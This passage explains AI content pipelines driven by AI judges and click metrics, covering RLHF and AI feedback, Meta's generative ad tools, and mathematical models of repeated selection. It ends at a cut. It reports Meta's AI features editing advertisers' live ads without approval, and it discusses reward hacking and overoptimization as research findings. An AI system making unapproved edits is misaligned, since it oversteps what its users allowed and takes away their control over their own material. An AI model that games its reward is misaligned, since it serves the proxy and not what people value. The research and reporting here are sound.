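# AI content pipelines steered only by AI judges and engagement metrics

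## How the pipeline works and where human judgment can drop out

In a content pipeline steered by AI judges and engagement metrics, one AI model produces material such as advertisements, posts or chat replies, a second model scores it, and recorded user behaviour determines what the first model learns next. Engagement means user behaviour that a computer can count, such as clicks, purchases, time spent, return visits and reactions. In the purest form of this pipeline, nobody reads individual items to decide whether they are good. The appeal is cost, because a language model can write thousands of versions of an advertisement for almost nothing, while having people compare them is slow and expensive. Most systems that companies have publicly described still keep a person somewhere in the process.

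### One pass through the loop

Take an invented online shop that wants an advertisement for a steel kettle.

1. The generator, the model that produces the content, receives the kettle's description and price and writes 50 short texts.
2. An AI judge, a language model that scores or compares outputs in place of a person, checks the texts against written instructions (the claims must match the description, for instance) and keeps four.
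3. An advertising platform shows each of the four to 10,000 people, whom it picks at random.
4. The platform counts. Text A draws 200 clicks and text B draws 260, so their click-through rates (clicks divided by showings) are 2.0% and 2.6%. If 13 of the people who clicked on B buy the kettle, B's click-through conversion rate, the share of showings that end in a purchase, is 0.13%.
5. A reward model learns from these results, and from those of many earlier advertisements, to predict which of two texts will draw more clicks.
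6. The generator writes new texts, the reward model scores them at once, and training makes high-scoring texts more likely. The next pass starts with the changed generator.

The pipeline uses a reward model because clicks come in slowly and every test uses real traffic. Once trained, the model can score any number of texts that no customer has seen. Many reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which assigns each text a single score r and sets the probability that text B beats text A at 1 / (1 + e^(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded winners.

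The closest published counterpart to the kettle example comes from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. *AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for video advertisements that uses a reserved share of traffic to show users 12 generated videos for the same product at random. The videos with the highest and lowest click-through rates become the winner and loser of a pair, and a month of logs supplied a million such pairs. The reward model then picked the winner in 60.85% of pairs it had not seen, where guessing would give 50%. Bu and colleagues attribute the modest accuracy partly to missing data about individual viewers. Chance must also play a part, because a video could enter the data after 1,000 showings. At a click-through rate of 2%, luck alone typically moves a rate measured on so few showings by about 0.4 percentage points. Training on this signal together with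 an AI judge's scores still raised the click-through rate by 2.72%, relative to the same system before that training, in an A/B test, a live experiment that randomly gives users different versions and compares the results.

Some systems stop before the sixth step. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Meta that leaves the generator unchanged. A model trained on past A/B tests ranks the generator's texts, the generator uses the ranking to produce new ones, and a live test selects from those that remain. In the main test of 50 advertisements, the one the ranking model scored highest finished 43rd, but the model's top 30 contained five of the six that beat the best human-written text. A reward model can evidently be useful as a coarse filter and still be badly wrong about a single item.

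### From human labels to AI labels and clicks

Most of this machinery comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a language model on people's comparisons of its outputs. In an early version, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people picked the best of four texts, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and the generator trained against the reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method at OpenAI with 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers and then ranked the model's own. The contractors preferred the resulting model's answers to those of a model more than 100 times its size that hadn't been trained this way. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the model had learned the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly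 their labellers and researchers.

A generator that trains only to raise its score tends to find odd texts that the reward model overrates. The standard guard is a KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler, two statisticians), which discourages the generator from moving far from its starting model. Training then maximizes, on average over the texts produced,

reward − β × log(probability under the new generator / probability under the starting model),

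where β sets the strength of the penalty. A text that the new generator produces ten times as readily as the old one loses about 2.3β points. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) gives the purpose as preventing drift towards language that scores highly but is unnatural or poor, a failure known as reward hacking. The penalty measures distance only. It takes as much from a good new idea as from a bad one.

RLHF had already moved people one step away from the outputs. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model of human preferences scores the outputs during the final training, with no person watching. Two later substitutions moved people further away.

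Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic replaced some human labels with AI ones. They wrote roughly ten principles in plain language, showed a language model two replies to the same prompt, and asked it as a multiple-choice question which reply better fitted a principle. They used the answers to train the reward model for harmlessness but kept human labels for helpfulness. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this method as using the probability that an AI prefers one reply in place of the probability that a person would, so the results then depend on how well the two match. Another review, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), describes human feedback as noisy with little bias and AI feedback as the reverse. The difference matters at scale because collecting more labels averages out noise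 but does not reduce bias. One suspected bias is self-preference, an AI judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants.

The second substitution replaced stated preferences with behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that expert annotators poorly represent the people who use a chatbot, and they trained a reward model at Meta on users' heart reactions. Advertising systems already had an equivalent signal in clicks. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained its reward model on aggregate performance metrics.

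A system can make both substitutions at once. When ByteDance's generator drafts a video, 60% of its reward comes from the model trained on clicks and 40% from an AI judge that applies a written list of quality standards.

### Five places where a person can judge

Direct human judgment means a person examines an output and decides whether it is good by some standard. A pipeline can include this judgment, or something close to it, in five places.

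Somebody has to choose the objective, however automated the pipeline is. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) states its objective as a formula: find the generator settings that give the highest expected click-through rate. Choosing that objective is a decision about a whole class of outputs before any of them exists. Bai and colleagues make the same point about principles, which developers have to choose even if the choice stays hidden.

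People can also label examples. For ByteDance's AI judge, advertising experts summarized the quality standards and three annotators compared each pair of videos. The researchers kept only the 10,000 pairs on which all three agreed, which made the training labels consistent but left out the cases where taste differs.

A third chance comes when staff try out a trained model before its release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes experts who spend time talking to each new ChatGPT model to catch what automated tests and A/B tests miss. The company informally calls these sessions "vibe checks".

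A pipeline can also drop human approval of each item before the public sees it. Meta's advertising system kept this step, with people reviewing the candidate texts before the live test began. People had also written the texts the generator started from.

Last, a person can handle complaints. Complaints cover only the faults that users notice and bother to report, so a misleading kettle advertisement will draw none if no user realizes it is misleading.

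In the pure case, human judgment is absent from the three middle places: an AI judge supplies the labels, a new model goes live if it meets a threshold on some metric, and items reach users without a person reading them first. People still choose the objective. They may also handle complaints, and whoever does so can withdraw an advertisement or stop the system, but this happens outside the loop and doesn't train the generator. If the company feeds the number of complaints into training, that number becomes one more aggregate metric. Earlier human judgments also still influence the models. The ByteDance judge was trained on annotators' judgments, and Anthropic's harmlessness training began with a model that human feedback had already made helpful. But those judgments were about earlier outputs, and the generator has changed since then.

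### Clicks, reactions and judgments

A person who clicks on the kettle advertisement may want a kettle, may be curious about a strange claim, or may have touched the screen by accident. The click comes before the person has used the product, and it doesn't show by what standard the advertisement was good. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) reports a study that tracked search engine users' eyes and compared their clicks with relevance ratings made by hand. It found clicks "informative but biased", and more trustworthy for comparing two results than for grading one, which is a good reason for the pairwise training described above.

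Silence is even harder to interpret, because a user may like a reply without acting on it. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) write the observed signal as Y = Y\* × T. Y\* is 1 if the user liked the reply, and T is 1 if the user is inclined to act on it, for example by copying the text, so Y is 1 only when both are. Suppose users like 60% of factual answers and 60% of casual replies, but copy 50% of the factual answers they like and only 5% of the casual replies they like. The copy rates would be 30% and 3%. A reward model that treats every uncopied reply as disliked would then push the generator towards factual answers, even though users like both kinds equally.

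Even a perfect record of people's choices would not fully capture their considered preferences, which *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) defines as the choices they would make with adequate information, better options and enough self-control. The paper distinguishes these from revealed preferences, which are choices among the options people happen to notice.

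Thumbs-up buttons and heart reactions sit on the border between human judgment and engagement metrics. A user who presses one is deliberately expressing an opinion, and a thumbs-down can be a real judgment that an answer was bad. At Meta, about 0.1% of chatbot messages received a heart. Han and colleagues labelled those messages 1 and the rest 0, and trained a model to predict the probability of a heart. They observed that hearts clustered in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and that users often gave them to end a chat warmly, but the labels include none of these reasons. OpenAI likewise lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down among the aggregate metrics it examines in A/B tests. A rate or total over many users records what they did but not why, so reactions used this way belong with engagement metrics. If an employee opened the conversation behind a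 thumbs-down and worked out what had gone wrong, that would be direct human judgment.

ByteDance's AI judge agreed with human annotators on 69.5% of video pairs but with the click rankings on only 53.3%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Noise in the click data explains some of the difference, and Bu and colleagues suspect that most of the videos already met a basic standard. The generator also improved mainly on whichever measure it was trained on. When trained with only the click-based reward, its videos beat those of its earlier version 61% of the time by the click model's scoring and 52% by the judge's. With only the judge's reward, the figures were 51% and 60%. The same models supplied the rewards and scored the results, so this circular evaluation probably overstates each generator's improvement on its own measure.

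### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The shop's click-through rate is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the shop cares about, perhaps customers who are glad they bought the kettle. While nobody is optimizing for clicks, advertisements that get more of them may well be better. Once a generator trains on the click-through rate, a clearer description and a misleading promise earn the same reward if they draw the same clicks. Overoptimization means pushing a proxy so far that the real goal stops improving or gets worse. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends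 on how often the proxy and the goal differ by extreme amounts.

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that a bug in Microsoft's search engine Bing gave some users very poor results, and that queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. People had to search again, and the advertisements looked better beside the bad results. Microsoft used both numbers to track its progress. Engineers recognized the bug, but a system trained to increase either number would have been rewarded for keeping it.

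### What each kind of evidence can show

Randomized field experiments are the best single way to establish that a change in content caused a change in behaviour, and the textbook chapter *Introduction and Motivation* ranks them well above observational studies and expert opinion. However, they cover only the metrics that someone chose and only the weeks of the test, and they "tell you which variant won, not why" (Kohavi, 2016). On advertising platforms, even the choice of winner can be misleading. *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) shows that platforms steer each advertisement to a different mix of people during the test, so the comparison mixes the effect of the content with the effect of the audience. ByteDance tried to avoid this by choosing randomly among 12 videos.

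Laboratory work gives up realism for control. A test of an AI judge can isolate a bias by holding the quality of a text steady and varying who wrote it, but it doesn't show how much that bias matters once clicks also steer the system. Researchers can also simulate an audience by giving language models personas and asking them to react as customers or voters would. This lets them push training further than a company would dare with real users. *LLM-Auction* (2025), which simulates clicks on advertisements inside chatbot answers, describes its set-up as a "controlled sandbox" and no substitute for real feedback. Theoretical work gives up even more realism. A proof establishes what follows from its assumptions, but someone still has to check whether a given platform meets them.

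Company disclosures are often the only source on how a working system is built, and the company chooses which numbers to publish. A detailed account of a product failure can show that a fault got past every check in place at the time, but it can't establish a failure rate and seldom isolates a single cause. Audits and surveys come closest to measuring the gap between what people click and what they say they want. However, people also misreport what they want, and an audit of a feed that ranks human-written posts is only indirect evidence about a generator that learns to write posts.

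## What companies disclose about automating content production

In Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*, published in May 2025, Zuckerberg described an advertising service in which a business would name the outcome it wants and what it will pay, connect its bank account, and then only "read the results that we spit out". He said Meta had first automated the measurement of results, then much of the targeting (choosing who sees an advertisement). He thought the company was "pretty close" to automating the creative (the text, images and video) too.

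Zuckerberg was making a forecast in the interview, though PPC Land (2026), a news site about digital advertising, later described it in the present tense as a product roadmap. He added that businesses would always be able to bring their own material. He described the same "end goal" in Stripe's *A conversation with Mark Zuckerberg*. His version leaves the business with two of the five places where a person can judge, choosing the objective and complaining. The business would also depend on figures from the company it is paying.

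By late 2026 Meta offered many of the parts of an automated content pipeline. Its manuals still include instructions for advertisers to review AI-made material before it runs, but several advertisers have found edits in their live campaigns that nobody on their side had approved.

### What the advertiser supplies and what Meta generates

Meta calls its tools for altering and generating advertisements Advantage+ creative. The advertiser uploads an image or video, text and a link. Meta's *Get Started with Advantage+ Creative*, a manual for software developers from February 2026, lists 20 features that can then change this material, and the advertiser can opt in or out of each. The manual gives opt-in as the default for only one feature, which fits images to different positions in the apps.

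Some features only rearrange what the advertiser supplied, for example by using a headline as the main text when Meta's system predicts a better result. Others produce new material. If an advertiser opts into features that the manual classes as generated with AI, the developer has to create the advertisement paused, look at previews and then switch it on. The documented procedure therefore includes human approval, although the advertiser doesn't always see everything that will run.

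| Feature | What the system does | What the advertiser can check first |
|---|---|---|
| Text generation | Writes variations from the original text, earlier advertisements or the business's page | The suggested texts |
| Background generation | Makes several backgrounds for a product and delivers the one the audience is most likely to respond to | A preview for the mobile feed, or a stock sample if the real one isn't ready |
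| Voiceover translation | Translates speech in a video and imitates the speaker's voice | The first six seconds; the system makes the full version after publication |
| AI stickers | Adds stickers and places them where they are likely to perform best | The manual's list of features with previews omits them |

Meta's *Get Started with the Generative AI Features on Marketing API* (2026) makes advertisers responsible for previewing the generated material and gives no warranty that it is accurate. The manual's own example shows why someone should check it. The first text listed, "Buy some cool LED TV at cheap price", appears to be the advertiser's. The other versions add claims of an "unbeatable price" and "high-quality options", which the first text does not support. An advertiser who objects to one suggestion has to create a new advertisement with text generation switched off.

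Background generation is closest to the kettle example because the system both makes the variants and picks among them. The advertiser may approve the idea of generated backgrounds after seeing one, but the system chooses which background each audience gets based on predicted response.

### The tools of June and October 2026

In June 2026, at the Cannes Lions advertising festival, Meta presented a tool that connects more of the steps. According to PPC Land (2026), the tool shows marketers which advertisements are performing and why, generates new ones from that analysis and tests them, using the results of each round in the next. A "brand memory" learns a company's tone from its existing advertisements. Meta described the purpose as "closing the loop between what's performing and what comes next" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches advanced AI ad features*).

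Meta was still testing the tool with selected advertisers, and marketers were to use it to plan their own next steps. Meta was also testing a workflow that would strengthen human approval by letting an advertiser's team comment on and agree to changes inside the tool.

In another June announcement, by contrast, Meta said that from that summer its system would take a product's title, price, description and availability and assemble the best-performing advertisement for each viewer in real time. Hale (2026), in *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*, summarized the advertiser's remaining job as providing context and guidance. Because each advertisement is assembled only when a viewer opens the app, nobody can approve it beforehand, though the advertiser can check the inputs and perhaps a sample of the combinations.

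Meta's October tools automated more of the campaign's management. *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes an assistant that can generate creative material, update the targeting and change the budget. Meta was adding a memory of what the advertiser had tried in the previous quarter, and was testing a way for brands to upload their strategy and rules on tone. The advertiser directs the assistant through conversation, according to a Taiwanese news report, *Meta廣告週秀AI行銷新招 智慧工具包辦廣告製作與購物* (葉, 2026). Meta had also made its tool for turning still images into video ads generally available, and it planned scheduled tasks such as automatic performance reports.

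A person who instructs the assistant still chooses the objective and can reject the result. However, Meta also lets advertisers connect outside AI tools, including Claude and ChatGPT, to build and manage campaigns, so the assistant's instructions may come from another model acting on something a person wrote weeks earlier.

A company can retrain a generator on campaign results, as Meta's researchers did in the experiment with Facebook advertising text, or it can leave the model unchanged and include past results in its input. The June and October tools, as Meta describes them, do at least the second. For example, the expanded text generator uses past performance to suggest different messages. Both methods can favour whatever drew responses before, but retraining can also spread a pattern learned from one advertiser's customers to everyone who uses the model. The product descriptions don't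 make clear whether Meta also retrains these tools' models on campaign results.

### Edits that advertisers had not approved

Human approval fails if the person doesn't know there is anything to approve. In June 2026 the American outdoor retailer REI ran an Instagram advertisement for a bicycle with a second pair of handlebars growing out of its saddle, a missing crank arm and brakes on the wrong side of the wheel. The bicycle maker had supplied a photograph from a professional shoot. REI said that Meta had automatically enrolled it in an AI personalization tool, which altered the image. According to PPC Land, the advertisement ran for about a week, and REI removed it after users on Reddit and Instagram mocked it. People caught the fault only at the last of the five places, complaints, and only because anyone could see that the bicycle was impossible.

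The bookseller Bookshop.org found that one of its advertisements contained an illustration none of its staff had made. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* that an account update had opted the company into a generative feature. The agency Exverus pulled live advertisements to remove translations, links and generated images, including from campaigns where nobody had enabled the features.

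In Marketing Brew's *Meta's AI push has made its way into ad creative* (2026), the head of the clothing brand Snag Tights says Meta's tools had modified its ads without its knowledge. The brand wrote in a Facebook post that it had opted out of every AI feature it could. The agency Formada Social found that AI features turned back on when it duplicated ads it had already approved.

Meta (2025) told developers that advertisers could opt out of Advantage+ creative features at any time. A spokesperson later told Marketing Brew that advertisers can also turn off AI creative testing in their account settings, that Meta runs the tests on "a small share of ad impressions" to improve performance, and that advertisers are "always in control of their experience". She declined to discuss individual cases on the record. Meta turned off testing for Snag Tights' account when the company asked.

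The manuals and the complaints can both be accurate, because the preview procedure covers features that a developer requests for a particular advertisement, while the disputed edits seem to come mostly from account settings and tests that Meta starts. An opt-out gives advertisers less control than approval does. It lets them refuse a whole class of edits in advance if they find the setting, but it doesn't require a person to review each edit.

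Meta's new commercial terms, effective October 30, 2026, make this gap riskier for advertisers. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* that, according to the trade magazine Adweek, advertisers become "solely responsible" for whatever Meta's AI features create or change, including features that Meta switches on itself. The earlier terms made them responsible for AI tools they chose to use. The new terms don't ensure that advertisers have seen each edit, and running advertisements after the change counts as acceptance. Rijo could not open the new text to check Adweek's quotations, so the exact scope of the change is less certain than its general direction.

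### Learning why an advertisement worked

Even advertisers who like the results may be unable to learn from them. Liz DeAngelis, a managing director at the agency Brainlabs, made this complaint in a November 2026 column reported in *Brainlabs warns Meta's AI creative could leave brands unsure what worked* (Rijo, 2026). A traditional test changes one thing, such as the product photograph or the opening line, so the advertiser can use the finding in its next campaign or on another platform. If Meta keeps generating variations without detailed reports of what changed, she wrote, "we might know that performance improved without knowing what actually improved it".

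Suppose the kettle shop's sales rise in a week when the system has changed the advertisement's background, shortened its headline and shifted it to older viewers. The shop doesn't know which version people clicked on or why, so it can't tell whether to order new photographs, rewrite its website or do nothing.

DeAngelis offered no campaign data, and the column included no response from Meta. Meta's products offer the closest thing to an answer. Since July 2025, its campaign software, Ads Manager, has let advertisers compare AI-made image variants with their originals. This helps show which version did better, but only afterwards, and it doesn't isolate the cause. The comparison may also mislead if Meta showed the versions to different kinds of people, a problem Braun and Schwartz identified in platform tests. The June tool goes further and is meant to show why an advertisement performs. But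 unless Meta's system varies one element at a time for randomly chosen viewers, its explanation is a guess from past patterns. DeAngelis recommends trying the tools on a small, defined part of a campaign with a clear comparison, which would at least show whether the tools as a whole helped.

In June, Meta announced that each dollar spent on its advertising brings in $4.13 of sales on average, 25% more than in 2022. The estimate covers more than 1 million campaigns during one week in April 2026. According to PPC Land, the method uses randomized experiments to count sales that would not have happened without the advertising, which is much better than crediting Meta with every purchase that follows a click. But the average combines the effects of targeting, ranking and creative material, so it doesn't show how much the generated content contributed.

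### Video feeds, customer chats and human reviewers

Zuckerberg expected the same change in the feeds around the ads. In the Stratechery interview, he described a period when Meta's apps showed posts from friends, a period when they added recommended posts from professional creators, and a coming period with a "huge explosion" of personalized AI-generated content. He expected the older kinds of content to remain. Meta's Vibes and OpenAI's Sora app, both launched in September 2025, were early feeds of AI-generated video. Users wrote the prompts and could look at each video before deciding to share it, so a person still approved what was posted, though possibly only because it amused them. Much less human judgment would be involved if a company's system also wrote the prompts and used viewing time to choose the next ones.

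Meta also automates conversations with customers. Meta's *Conversations 2026* (2026) introduced Business Agent, which answers a company's customers on WhatsApp and can recommend products and complete sales. According to Meta, more than 1 million businesses were using it by late June. Each business sets the conditions for an employee to take over. This keeps a person available for difficult cases, but no employee reads the ordinary replies before they go out, and a smooth conversation that sells a customer the wrong product may never meet those conditions. Meta's Creator Studio app keeps more human control by drafting replies to comments in a creator's voice and having the creator approve everything before it posts, according to Stacked Marketer's *Meta goes all-in on AI, from creator tools to content review*.

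Companies can also use models to check content, and the effect depends on which human role the model fills. Advertising reviewers decide whether an item may run, and moderators decide whether it may stay up, so a model in either role replaces human approval or complaint handling. Search-quality raters grade how well results answer a query, and engineers use the grades to train or test the search engine. Replacing these raters removes human labels, and any error in the model's grading can then spread to every system that learns from its grades. How closely AI labels match human ones is a separate research problem.

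People still write the rules in all three cases, but checking content against rules is narrower than judging its quality. The REI bicycle passed whatever review Meta applied to it, and a reviewer who looks only for banned products or hateful language would have no reason to check whether a bicycle has the right number of handlebars.

### Objectives, weights and failures

Meta's developer manual repeatedly says that a feature will act when doing so is "likely to improve performance", but it does not define performance. The word could mean clicks, purchases or seconds of attention, and a system optimized for one can behave quite differently from a system optimized for another. The weight given to each goal matters as much. ByteDance's researchers published how they divided the reward between clicks and the AI judge, but a product page could read the same whatever the split. Outsiders can therefore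 learn from announcements and manuals which settings exist, but not what the generator is being trained to maximize.

Failures are just as hard to count. The Next Web's *Meta is pushing brands onto its AI ad tools* reports that eight advertisers and agency executives told Business Insider that cleaning up after Meta's AI had become routine. Meta's marketing chief, Alex Schultz, said more than 8 million advertisers were using the company's generative tools. The eight people's experiences are weak evidence about other advertisers', because journalists look for people with complaints and satisfied advertisers have little reason to call.

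Meta has disclosed roughly how often people edit the output of one of its internal AI systems. In October 2026, three of its engineers explained that an AI agent had worked in demonstrations but started to hallucinate in production. They split it into 14 specialized agents under fixed routing rules. Rijo reports that about two-thirds of the new system's changes go in without significant human edits, which implies that people correct roughly a third. Meta can produce that figure because its staff review each change.

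## Theory of what repeated generation and selection favours

Outsiders may not know what a company trains its generator to maximize, but they can work out where repeated selection leads for a given objective. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied a loop in which a generator makes candidates, a selector picks some of them by a reward, and the generator retrains on the picks. Their motivating case was Midjourney, an image generator that offers a user four versions of a picture. The user enlarges a favourite, and the enlarged pictures go into a public dataset that can be used to train later models. People do the selecting in this case, but the mathematics requires only a reward, so the same results apply if the selection is made by an AI judge or by customers' clicks.

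### The selection update

In each round the generator draws K candidates, and candidate x wins with probability

e^r(x) / (sum of e^r over all K candidates),

where r is the reward. With two candidates this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The generator then retrains until its outputs have the same distribution as the winners. It never receives the scores or the losing candidates. For a very large pool of candidates, Ferbach and colleagues prove that

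new probability of x = old probability of x × e^r(x) / (average of e^r over current outputs).

An output's selection factor is e^r(x). Dividing by the average factor makes the probabilities add up to 100% again. An output therefore becomes more probable only if its factor is above the current average, which rises as high-scoring outputs spread.

Real pools are finite, and the exact multiplier is then the expected value of

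K × e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + sum of e^r over K − 1 rivals),

with the rivals drawn at random from the generator's current outputs. The fraction can't exceed 1, so the multiplier can't exceed K. When the selector chooses between pairs, for example, no output can more than double its share in one round. Small pools slow selection down without changing its direction.

The update is also closely related to reinforcement learning from human feedback. After t rounds with large pools, an output's probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(t × r(x)). The best solution to training with a KL penalty of strength β is proportional to the starting probability times e^(r(x)/β). Ferbach and colleagues point out that t rounds of selection therefore match one complete training run with β = 1/t. Ten rounds correspond to a penalty strength of 0.1 and a hundred rounds to 0.01. So a penalty measured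 from the previous round's generator only slows the drift. To limit the total drift, developers have to measure the penalty from the original model.

### Three kinds of headline

In a hypothetical example, a publisher's generator writes 70% plain, 25% teasing and 5% exaggerated headlines, and clicks give them selection factors of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 respectively. The average factor is initially 0.70 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 1.2 + 0.05 × 1.5 = 1.075, so after one round the share of exaggerated headlines rises to 5% × 1.5 / 1.075, or about 7%.

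| | Plain | Teasing | Exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| After 1 round | 65% | 28% | 7% |
| After 10 rounds | 14% | 30% | 56% |
| After 20 rounds | 0.4% | 5% | 94% |
| After 10 rounds, choosing between pairs | 42% | 37% | 20% |
| After 10 rounds, large pool and an AI judge | 27% | 61% | 12% |

A modest advantage compounds, so over ten rounds the exaggerated headlines' factor of 1.5 multiplies to about 58, while the teasing headlines' factor of 1.2 multiplies to about 6. Teasing headlines gain share at first because they outperform plain ones. They reach about 37% of all headlines after six rounds, then decline once exaggerated headlines have raised the average factor above 1.2.

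The last row adds an AI judge that marks exaggeration down. If the judge's score adds to the click reward, the factors multiply. Here the judge multiplies the factor for exaggerated headlines by 0.8, which lowers it to 1.2. Exaggerated headlines no longer gain on teasing ones, but they still gain on plain ones, and their share more than doubles. For their share to shrink from the first round, the judge's multiplier would have to be below about 0.7. A judge can penalise the right trait too weakly to reduce it, and its designers can't tell from its scores alone, because the outcome also depends on how strongly clicks favour exaggeration.

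### Loss of diversity and the effect of reference data

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r, which they call the expected reward, never falls in this loop. In each round it rises by at least

(K − 1)/K × (variance of e^r) / (highest selection factor).

In the first round of the headline example with a large pool, the formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.011, and the actual gain is 0.016. Selection depends on differences between outputs and eventually removes them, so the variance tends to zero, but it need not fall steadily. Among the headlines, it rises from 0.017 to 0.036 over the first ten rounds as the mix becomes more even, then drops to 0.006 by the twentieth. A publisher that checked the variety of its headlines early on might therefore find nothing wrong.

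In the limit of repeated selection and retraining, only the highest-reward outputs that the starting model could already produce remain. Outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions to one another. Diversity would therefore fall even if clicks measured quality perfectly. This theorem assumes that each retraining reproduces the distribution of the selected outputs exactly, which real training only approximates.

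The researchers also ran the loop on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When the reward was a classifier's estimated probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, the generator was producing almost nothing but aeroplanes within ten rounds. In another test, they rewarded the classifier's confidence, whatever class it chose. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions drifted further apart with every round. An advertising system that rewards clicks could drift in the same way towards whichever products or styles draw them, even though nobody asked for that.

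Mixing in reference data, such as human-made pictures or the original model's outputs, limits the drift. Ferbach and colleagues proved that if the selector picks one of K outputs, and selected outputs make up less than 1/K of each round's training data, no output's probability can rise above a fixed multiple of its reference level. If the selector chooses between pairs and selected outputs make up a third of the data, that multiple is two, so the exaggerated headlines could never pass 10%. The average of e^r still stays above its starting value, so the publisher keeps some of the benefit of selection.

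That guarantee does not hold for very large pools, but the drift may still stop. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for where the shares settle when the pool is very large and preferences stay fixed. If half of every round's headlines come from the original mix, the formula gives about 64% plain, 28% teasing and 8% exaggerated. The drift stops only if the original mix stays in every round's data.

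People can also influence the loop through reference data, without judging its current outputs, because someone has to write or collect the examples and decide on the proportions. Wei and colleagues treat the choice as a budget problem. In one image experiment, they wanted four expensive classes to keep a share of at least 8% each. An even mix of reference pictures making up half the training data cost 41,000 units and missed the target for all four. A mix designed to meet the target did so at a cost of 44,043 units, with reference pictures making up only a third of the data. But the designers have to know in advance which kinds of output they want to protect.

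### When selection raises what users value

So far a single reward has both selected the outputs and measured their worth. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, separate the two. They imagine a platform that pays people to pick bad outputs on a rival's site. Ordinary users pick by their true reward r, and a share φ of the picks follows a different reward s. For large pools the update becomes

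new probability = old probability × [(1 − φ) × e^r(x) / (average of e^r) + φ × e^s(x) / (average of e^s)].

Nothing in the formula depends on malice. The reward s could equally be a click rate or an AI judge's score, while r stands for what users would choose on reflection (two-level models of user preference make a similar split). In a pipeline without direct human judgment, φ is close to 1, and the first term disappears. The update then gives

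change in the average of e^r = (covariance of e^r and e^s over current outputs) / (average of e^s).

Covariance is positive when outputs that are above average on one measure tend to be above average on the other. What users value therefore rises in a round if its exponentiated reward correlates positively with the one used for selection, and falls if the correlation is negative. When φ is smaller, the picks that follow r add a term that is never negative and can outweigh a slightly negative covariance.

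Wei and Zhang also state bounds for finite pools, but the large-pool equation is safer to rely on because the gain the bounds guarantee is slightly too large when the covariance is positive. If r and s are both the click reward in the headline example and φ is close to 1, their bound guarantees a first-round gain of nearly 0.017 for a large pool, but the actual gain is 0.016.

The words "over current outputs" matter most, because selection changes the outputs. Suppose the publisher's readers, after finishing the articles, would value plain headlines at 1.0, teasing ones at 1.3 and exaggerated ones at 0.8, where these numbers are values of e^r. Headlines are selected by clicks as before, but without the judge. At the start, the correlation between value and clicks is about 0.28. Average value rises from 1.065 to 1.074 over three rounds, returns to its starting level after five rounds and falls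 to 0.98 after ten, below the 1.0 it would be if every headline were plain. By then the correlation is −0.73, although the average click factor has risen throughout, from 1.075 to 1.34.

The readers and the factors stay the same, but the mix of headlines changes. At first, the most common comparison is between a plain headline and a teasing one, and the better headline also draws more clicks. As plain headlines become rare, more comparisons are between teasing and exaggerated headlines, and in those the worse headline draws more clicks. A company that measured the correlation only once, on its original content, would have good evidence that clicks track value, but this would no longer be true a few rounds later. With the judge's multiplier of 0.8, average value after ten rounds would instead be about 1.16, so even a judge too weak to make exaggerated headlines less common can keep selection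 useful.

Wei and Zhang tested biased selection on CIFAR-10 with simulated users who ranked the image classes in a fixed order, with aeroplanes first. They then reversed 20% of the preference labels. When an algorithm chose which labels to reverse, the generator ended up producing mainly the least-liked classes. When the labels were reversed at random, it still produced a reasonable number of pictures from the favourite classes, although results varied between runs. Systematic errors in a minority of labels can therefore do far more damage than the same number of random errors. Mixing in real pictures pulled the outputs back towards the real distribution but not towards the users' favourites, so reference data can't correct a selector that favours the wrong outputs.

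### Measured overoptimization curves

Researchers have measured the same rise and fall in language models. An early paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), avoided the cost of human labels by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. The researchers then optimized answers against the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

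They measured the distance d from the starting model as the square root of the KL divergence, the quantity that a KL penalty restrains. They compared two methods. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, while reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. The gold score followed

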